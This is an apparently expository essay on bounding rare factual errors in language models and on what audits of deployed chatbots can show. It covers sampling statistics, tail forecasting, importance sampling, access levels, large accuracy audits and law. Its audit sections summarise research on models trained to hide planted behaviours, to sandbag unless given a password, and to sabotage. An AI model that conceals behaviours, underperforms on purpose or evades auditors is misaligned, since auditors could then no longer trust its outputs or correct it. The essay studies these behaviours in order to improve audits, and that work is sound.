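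The bound of 0.1% also assumes that the 3,000 answers are independent. If they come from only 300 prompts, each sampled ten times, they provide less information, because answers to the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a sliding scale from groups whose answers are perfectly correlated, which count as one observation each, to groups whose answers are uncorrelated, in which every answer counts in full.

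A formula from survey statistics, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models, gives the values in between. With *m* answers per prompt and a correlation of ρ between answers to the same prompt, the effective number of answers is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho\,(m-1)}$$

With ten answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.8, the denominator is 8.2, so 3,000 answers are equivalent to about 366 independent answers. The upper bound rises to about 0.8%, or about 8,000 failures per million queries.

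But a run with no errors can't show what the correlation is, because correctness doesn't vary. The 0.8 has to come from other data, such as errors that the same model does make. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, handles repeated answers by resampling whole groups. That is sensible when there are some failures, but if all 300 prompts are free of failures, every resample will be too.

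A cautious tester can count each prompt once instead of estimating the correlation. If 300 prompts produce no failures, the upper bound on the share of prompts that fail at least once in ten draws is about 1%. The same bound applies to the failure rate for single answers, because a prompt is at least as likely to fail in ten draws as in one. In this example, this bound is only slightly higher than the estimated 0.8%.

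To put an upper limit on the overall failure rate, it is better to run 3,000 different prompts once each than 300 prompts ten times each. The prompts must differ in more than wording, because ten paraphrases of each of 300 questions also form 300 groups of related results. A set written by one language model may share features that make all of its prompts miss the same trigger.

Sampling several answers to each prompt is more useful for learning how the failure rate differs between prompts. Two models could both fail on 0.1% of answers, the first because it has a 0.1% chance of failing on every prompt and the second because it always fails on one prompt in 1,000. Only repeated sampling or token probabilities can distinguish these models, and the second would be much easier to fix.

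### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Jones and colleagues estimate rare failures from the prompts that come closest to causing one. They measure the probability *p* that each prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, then convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect a straight line at the top of the range:

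$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

Here ψ<sub>n</sub> is the score that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in a test and extend the line to larger numbers of prompts.

Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a failure probability *p* of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1%. The value of −ln *p* falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If this pattern continues, it falls by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then fail about 4.6% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%. A tester with access to token probabilities could make this forecast without ever having seen the model fail.

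To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, mostly with Claude models from 2024. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

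The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Errors were much smaller in a test of whether different system prompts would make a model choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power. In that test, forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average.

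The method assumes that test prompts come from the same population as prompts in later use, and that the ten highest scores show the shape of the tail. The second assumption is risky for triggers like the table of Australian states. If only one request in 50,000 asked for such a table, a test with 1,000 prompts would have about a 2% chance of including one. A line fitted to the other prompts could not predict the table's effect. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated beyond three orders of magnitude, and none of their tests involved factual errors.

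Importance sampling estimates how often one fixed prompt fails. The idea is to sample from an altered model that fails much more often, then correct for the alteration:

$$\hat{P}(\text{failure}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

The *x*<sub>i</sub> are *k* answers drawn from the altered model. The original model gives each answer probability *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub>), and the altered model gives it probability *q*(*x*<sub>i</sub>). The function *h*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 otherwise.

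For example, GPT-4o gives the old height a probability of 67.9% with the bank sentence in the prompt and 0.7% without it. A tester could sample with the sentence, see the error in about two thirds of the answers, and count each error as 0.7/67.9 of a failure. Averaging over all the answers gives the 0.7% rate without the sentence, and a few dozen samples would be enough for a good estimate. This is unnecessary for a single token whose probability the software already reports, but the same method works for long answers.

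Angell and colleagues altered their models by steering. With 500 to 1,000 samples, their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, and 500 could be enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. They also estimated hallucination rates with about 5% of the usual number of samples. Steering requires access to the weights, so outsiders can't use this version on most commercial models. The altered model must also fail in the same ways as the original. If it states the error in words that the original would almost never use, most sets of samples will give an estimate that is too low.

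The researchers also found that ordinary rewrites of a request could change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude. Rigid scoring is unlikely to explain this, because a judge model assessed the answers. A precise estimate of one prompt's failure probability may therefore be badly wrong for another prompt with the same meaning.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating how often random prompts make a model choose a particular token at temperature zero. The models were small transformers with one, two or four layers, and the prompts were made of independently drawn tokens, such as English words in random order. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random prompts to establish the target tokens' true rates, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then gave each estimation method only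 about 65,000 runs.

Two of the methods use importance sampling on the prompts, so they have to find prompts that produce the target token. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, doesn't need any. It records the network's activations for ordinary prompts and splits each activation into two parts. It then combines parts from different prompts, turning 65,000 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the token. This assumes that the two parts vary independently.

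In principle, such a method could estimate how often a trigger occurs without finding it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a kind of scrambled code. If the outputs behave like random numbers, the probability of a chosen code is easy to estimate, even though finding an input that produces it is practically impossible.

In practice, searching worked better. On the four-layer model, the best search method's estimates were typically off by a factor of about 5, compared with 9 for the decomposition and 14 for guessing the same rate for every token. These factors come from the paper's average squared errors on a logarithmic scale.

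Even these results depend on an adjustment, because Wu and Hilton corrected each method's estimates using the true rates, which a tester would not normally know. Parulekar and Liu (2026) raise this objection in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and compare the methods without the adjustment. On the same small models, the search methods often found no prompt that produced the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. The decomposition avoided zeros but generally overestimated the rates.

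Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It starts with activations typical of ordinary prompts and keeps those that come closest to producing the target token. It then makes varied copies of them and repeats the selection. If one in ten passes each of five stages, the estimated rate is one in 100,000. The estimates were less biased than the decomposition's, but their accuracy varied more from token to token.

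The staged method was generally more accurate when the researchers counted overestimates and underestimates about equally. The decomposition tended to overestimate, so it did better when they penalized underestimates much more heavily. Overestimating may be the safer mistake when the model's error is a wrong drug dose, but when the error is an outdated mountain height, it would mostly waste a tester's time.

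## What an audit of a deployed system can establish

An audit of a chatbot is an organised examination, usually by outsiders, whose conclusions other people will rely on. An auditor looking for a learned error might conclude that the error occurs, that its rate is below some bound on a stated set of prompts, or that it is absent. Black-box testing, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs, can support the first two conclusions but can't establish that the error is absent.

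### Why black-box tests cannot show absence

One authentic reply proves that an error occurs. A bound takes more work, because the auditor has to draw prompts at random from a stated population and count the failures. Let *e*(*x*) be the probability that the system states the error in answer to prompt *x*, and let *D* be the population of prompts. The claims of a bound and of absence are then

$$\text{bound: } \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[e(x)] \le b \qquad\qquad \text{absence: } e(x) \le \delta \text{ for every } x$$

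The bound *b* applies to an average over prompts of a stated kind, so it cannot establish that an error is absent, which is a claim about every possible prompt. The small threshold δ is necessary because plain sampling at any temperature above zero gives every token some probability. Even a model that had never seen the old height of Mount Bartle Frere would very rarely write "1,622".

A model can pass every test in an audit and still state the error under a prompt that the auditor didn't try. The test answers alone can't distinguish this model from one that would never state the error. Running more tests helps, but the untested prompts will always vastly outnumber the tested ones.

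*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes models deliberately trained to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The request for a table of Australian states worked like an accidental password, except that it brought out a wrong answer instead of a right one.

Angell and colleagues found that rewording prompts can, by itself, greatly change how often a model fails. Testing one prompt therefore may not show how the model will answer similar ones, which makes untested prompts matter more.

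An auditor can rule out an error only when there are few enough possible prompts to test them all. If a product accepts only the name of one of 500 mountains, inserts it into a fixed instruction and always picks the most likely token, the auditor can check all 500 answers. A chatbot accepts any text, so the auditor can't test every prompt.

### How testing differs from use

Even a well-measured bound applies only to the prompts it came from. Suppose the failure rate on the kinds of prompt in the test is at most *b*, and a share *u* of real use consists of kinds that the test left out. If nothing is known about those, the auditor can say only that

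$$\text{failure rate in use} \le (1-u)\,b + u$$

If the error rate is at most 0.1% on the kinds of prompt tested, and 2% of real use consists of other kinds, the overall error rate is at most about 2.1%. Ten times as many test prompts of the same kinds would lower this limit only to 2.01%, so the auditor would do better to find out what the untested 2% contains. This calculation assumes that the tested kinds of prompt appear in the same proportions in the test as in real use.

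Companies can change a model without announcing it, so an auditor's bound may apply to a system that nobody uses any more. Some developers let testers request a dated version through a programming interface. This keeps the model constant, but the interface may lack the system prompt, filters and search tool of the product that most people use. An auditor may need to test both the dated version, to get results that others can repeat, and the product, to find out what users see.

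A system prompt can determine whether a behaviour appears. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, some of them by synthetic document finetuning on reports about a fictitious model called PRISM-4. During the tests, the system prompt identified each model as PRISM-4. An auditor who left out that line might have seen different behaviour.

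Long conversations can also bring out behaviour that single questions do not. Some of the *AuditBench* models agreed with users who were wrong. An automated investigator identified this behaviour in 17 of 64 runs when it had only a chat interface, and in 41 when it could also read automated multi-turn test conversations. An audit that asks each factual question in a fresh conversation would not show whether the model keeps to the right answer after a user disputes it.

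Filters and search tools can hide a learned error without removing it from the model, as the blocked names in ChatGPT showed. A bound on the error rate measured with them on therefore holds only while they are on.

### What each kind of access adds

Auditors differ in how much of the system they can examine:

| Access | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Proof that an error occurs, and bounds on stated prompts | Prompts that nobody tried |
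| Token probabilities | How close a known wrong answer is to appearing | Wrong answers that nobody listed |
| Weights | A fixed version, tests without filters, probes, steering and further training | What the rest of the product does to the answer |
| Training data | Which false claims the model could have learned, and how common they were | Whether the model learned them, and errors that no document contains |
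| Usage logs | What people really ask, and what answers they received | Uses that have not happened yet |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least query access, because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system. It adds that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the auditor's queries go through the same system prompt, filters and tools as other users' queries. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that rigorous audits need more than query access. The two papers are compatible, since query access can be necessary but not sufficient.

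For learned errors, usage logs are probably the most underrated item in the table. Without them, an auditor has to guess the population *D*, and the bound is only as reliable as that guess. Logs also complement the training data, which would show that both 1,611 and 1,622 metres were in circulation. The auditor could then search the logs to count how often users received the old figure. But logs contain private conversations, so a company might have to run the search itself and let the auditor check a sample.

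### Exercises in which auditors look for a planted behaviour

More access should help an auditor, and the best way to measure how much is to plant a known behaviour in a model and test whether auditors find it. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of teaching the model not to confess. A language model acting as investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It made 16 attempts per model with each set of tools.

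| What the investigator could use | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and a stock of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and one special way of prompting | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a second model writing varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty, which needs the weights | 22.3% |

The special ways of prompting were to write the start of the model's reply, to make the model write the user's next message, and to make it continue raw text. They barely helped until a second model supplied varied prompts, partly because the investigator seldom used them well. When it could ask for raw text completion, it never did so in two thirds of its runs. (Many chat products don't offer these options, so "black-box" here means more than a chat window.)

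Access to the weights helped only a little. On the models trained on synthetic documents with the weaker concealment training, the investigator did better with tools that read or changed the network's activations, and the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment training, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than without them. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they did not have, so the investigator pursued false leads.

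One model had a planted behaviour of giving only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers. It behaved normally with everyone else, so ordinary chat rarely exposed the behaviour. When the investigator had the model write users' messages from varied starting points, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator could then test whether that claim changed the model's responses. The investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. This probably worked because the finetuning had focused on such users. A model that learned an old height from a few web pages among billions is much less likely to produce the prompt that brings it out.

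The scoring behind these success rates was lenient, since one right guess in ten was enough. A real auditor would have to decide which of ten suspicions to report. But nothing trains a model to conceal the height of a mountain, so an error in that height is easier to find for an auditor who asks about it. Thinking to ask is hard because the height is one fact among millions, whereas flattery can show up in almost any conversation.

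In the exercise by Taylor and colleagues, false alarms were as much of a problem as missed behaviours. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on some tests unless given the password, and three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The opposing team spent 160 person-hours on prompts, transcripts and probes, but classified only one of the five correctly and flagged all three harmless models. After 80 more hours, in which it could also train the models, it got two right. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved harmless ones too. The researchers caution that five models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate.

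Auditors have done better when nobody was trying to fool them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit methods on models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide the sabotage. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models. This is encouraging, but a method that detects only 37% of such models would still catch all three about one time in 20.

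### Estimating what an audit misses

Nobody knows the full list of errors in a deployed model, so the results look the same whether an audit missed an error or the error was never there. The direct way around this is to plant known errors in a copy of the model and have auditors who don't know what they are run the usual audit. The share they find, *s*, estimates the audit's detection rate. If the same audit finds *f* errors that nobody planted, the estimated total of unplanted errors is *f*/*s*.

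Suppose an audit finds 12 natural errors. The estimated total is 23 if the detection rate is 51.3%, the average across tools for the easiest group of models in *AuditBench*, and 54 if it is 22.2%, the average for the hardest group. The two groups had the same behaviours and differed only in training. The estimate is therefore useful only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the natural ones.

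The detection rate also determines how much comfort to take from an audit that finds nothing. If the probability that a given error is present was *p* before the audit, and the audit never raises false alarms, then afterwards it is

$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p\,(1-s)}{1-p\,s}$$

An audit might take weeks, and finding no error only modestly lowers the probability that the system has one. If that probability is 50% before the audit, a clean result lowers it to 39% for an audit that finds 35.5% of such errors, and to 30% for one that finds 58%.

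As far as the work covered here shows, no published exercise has tested whether auditors can find planted errors that depend on the prompt. A good test would mix false figures into training text that also contains the right ones, so that the model answers correctly under most prompts. Some errors should appear only in a certain format, such as a table. Some copies of the model should contain no planted error, to reveal false alarms. Planted errors may still be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on example conversations, and they warn that any narrow finetuning may leave clearer traces than behaviour that emerges more diffusely.

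### Large audits of chatbot accuracy

Several organisations have asked commercial chatbots factual questions and counted the wrong answers. Their headline figures for 2025 and 2026 range from 13.9% to 45%, largely because the organisations counted different things.

The highest figure came from a study by European public broadcasters, in which journalists scored more than 3,000 AI answers to questions about the news (European Broadcasting Union, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*). *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* states that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, but only 20% had major accuracy errors. Google's Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. A reader who took the 45% as the share of false answers would overstate the rate of major accuracy errors by more than a factor of two.

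The lowest figure came from questions about how to vote in the American midterm elections. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises reporting by the US public radio network NPR on a study of seven chatbots. In October 2026, 13.9% of the chatbots' answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained a mistake that could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude was wrong one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

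NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, chooses false claims that are already circulating and measures how often chatbots repeat them. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports a rise from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Changes to the products explain part of this rise. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that companies had made their chatbots decline fewer questions and had given them access to the web. A chatbot that refuses to answer can't repeat a falsehood, so the rate can rise even if the model has learned no new errors. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of just over 28% for 11 chatbots and ten claims.

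The figures for individual chatbots are much less certain than the averages. The Decoder reports error rates of 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini in August 2025. Those percentages would fit 3 and 5 failures in 30 prompts. If there were 30 prompts and the answers were independent, Claude's true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27% and Gemini's from about 6% to 35%. Those ranges overlap too much to rank the two chatbots.

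An audit's results also depend on how its questions are worded. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard in which chatbots were asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled. Every chatbot corrected the premise. Across 30 questions based on false narratives, chatbots debunked the claim about three quarters of the time. This tests whether a system resists a suggestion, but it doesn't measure the failure rate for neutral questions.

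The most relevant audit is *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, for which the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots answered many reliably but sometimes presented outdated information as current. *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, gives examples. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots correctly answered 2025 on some days and gave 2022 on others. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly asylum allowance as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. In mid-September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

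We would expect learned errors to make old values come and go, but the daily answers can't establish the cause. The chatbot may have sampled a less likely token, retrieved an old page, or received an update overnight. Asking each question several times a day, with search on and off, would help separate these causes. One of Gemini's mistakes was clearly a reasoning error instead. It gave 12,210 as the number of people who had crossed the Channel in small boats in the first half of 2026, because it had subtracted July's arrivals from a total that ran to 1 August. An audit that marks answers only as right or wrong would group this mistake with the old allowance.

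Daily repetition also makes the audit look larger than it is. If Full Fact's team asked every question every day, each chatbot gave 1,540 answers, but to only 22 questions. Even if a chatbot had answered all 22 correctly every time, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar questions it gets wrong would still have been about 13%, and that assumes the questions were chosen at random.

Comparisons over time need the same care. The report by the EBU and BBC covers many broadcasters, so its comparison with an earlier study by the BBC alone uses only the BBC's part of both. In that part, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%.

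### What the law requires

European privacy law is the clearest source of a duty to correct false statements in a chatbot's answers, but it covers only statements about people, not facts such as the height of a mountain. TechRadar's *EU ChatGPT Taskforce* sets out the relevant parts of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, Article 15 gives people access to the data a company holds on them, and Article 16 requires companies to correct inaccurate data.

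Europe's national privacy regulators set up a joint taskforce on ChatGPT, and their umbrella body, the EDPB (2024), published the taskforce's interim results. The taskforce accepted that OpenAI's warnings help users avoid misreading the answers, but found that the warnings "are not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024). According to the law firm William Fry, the taskforce also acknowledged that OpenAI processes the data to train a model, not to provide accurate information, but was concerned that users may take the output as fact. OpenAI has to prove that its safeguards work.

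Correcting an error is harder to arrange. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* notes that OpenAI steers users towards erasure when ChatGPT's technical complexity makes correction infeasible. But related facts often survive unlearning, so erasing a claim from the weights may be no easier than correcting it.

A person can show that a chatbot has made a false statement about them with one saved reply, but the company can't show by testing that the statement will never return. At most, it can offer a low upper bound on how often prompts about that person produce the statement, and explain whether it changed the weights, the training data or only a filter.

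The safety laws that California, New York and Illinois have adopted for developers of the largest models have a different purpose. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that only Illinois requires independent audits, under a law its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Starting in 2028, the law requires yearly audits of companies with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

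These audits check whether a company has met its duties on "catastrophic risk", so they do not cover ordinary factual errors. The engrossed bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. An outdated drug dose would not normally qualify, however many patients it harmed. The definition also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, as most learned errors are.

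While Illinois's frontier AI safety law was still a bill, the law firm Akerman observed that it did not, on its face, let the state decide which models or outputs are good or bad. An auditor could therefore find a company fully compliant with the law without asking its model any factual questions.

### Whether a low failure rate is enough

There is no legal standard for factual errors in general, so auditors have to choose one. The obvious candidate is a low failure rate on prompts that represent real use. This rate measures the errors people receive and gives no weight to strings of tokens that only an optimiser would find. Auditors can also use it to compare models. Searching for any failure at all doesn't allow this comparison, because a determined searcher will find some in every model. And since corrections can damage other answers, a developer who tries to fix every rare trigger may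 make the model worse for most users.

The objection is that an average treats all errors alike. The expected harm from an error depends on how often people send each prompt, how likely the error is to follow, and how much damage it does there:

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_x \text{use}(x)\; e(x)\; \text{harm}(x)$$

If every failure does about the same harm, minimising total harm means minimising the failure rate. But if a wrong dose for a child does 100,000 times as much harm as a wrong mountain height, then a dose error in one answer in a million matters as much as a height error in one answer in ten. A representative sample of 3,000 prompts would almost certainly miss the dose error.

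For most facts, a low error rate on representative traffic seems the right standard. Drug doses, voting deadlines and accusations of crimes also need a targeted search, in which auditors list the wrong answers known to be circulating and try many formats and contexts for each. The voting study took a step in this direction by separately counting the mistakes that could mislead a voter.

Auditors using targeted search still find only the errors they think to look for, which is why monitoring after release is useful. A company can search its logs for known wrong values and add new ones as users or journalists report them. Monitoring finds an error only after someone has received it, but it covers the prompts people actually write. Companies can also use it to check whether corrections worked. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims before and after publishing articles on them, and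 got misinformation from multiple models both times.

### What an audit report should state

A reader can judge a claim about a failure rate only if the report gives the details behind it. For Mount Bartle Frere, they might look like this:

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Model name and dated version, the interface, the system prompt, and whether search and filters were on |
| Dates | First and last day of testing, with any known updates in between |
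| Prompts | 3,000 different prompts drawn at random from a year of users' questions about Australian geography |
| Samples | One answer per prompt, at a temperature of 1, each in a new conversation |
| Scoring | A script searched for "1,622", "1622" and "5,322", and a person read every match |
| Result | No failures, so a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on prompts of this kind |
| Left out | Long conversations, uploaded files and languages other than English |
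| Detection rate | Share of planted errors that the same procedure found in a copy of the model |

If an audit finds failures, the report should list the wrong answers and give the failure rate for each format, along with the number of prompts tested. Full Fact's appendix includes its questions, benchmark answers and full analysis, so others can rescore the results. Because published questions can leak into training data, an auditor who plans to repeat the test could publish a random half of the prompts and keep the rest private. If the next model does much better on the published half, its developer probably trained it on those prompts.
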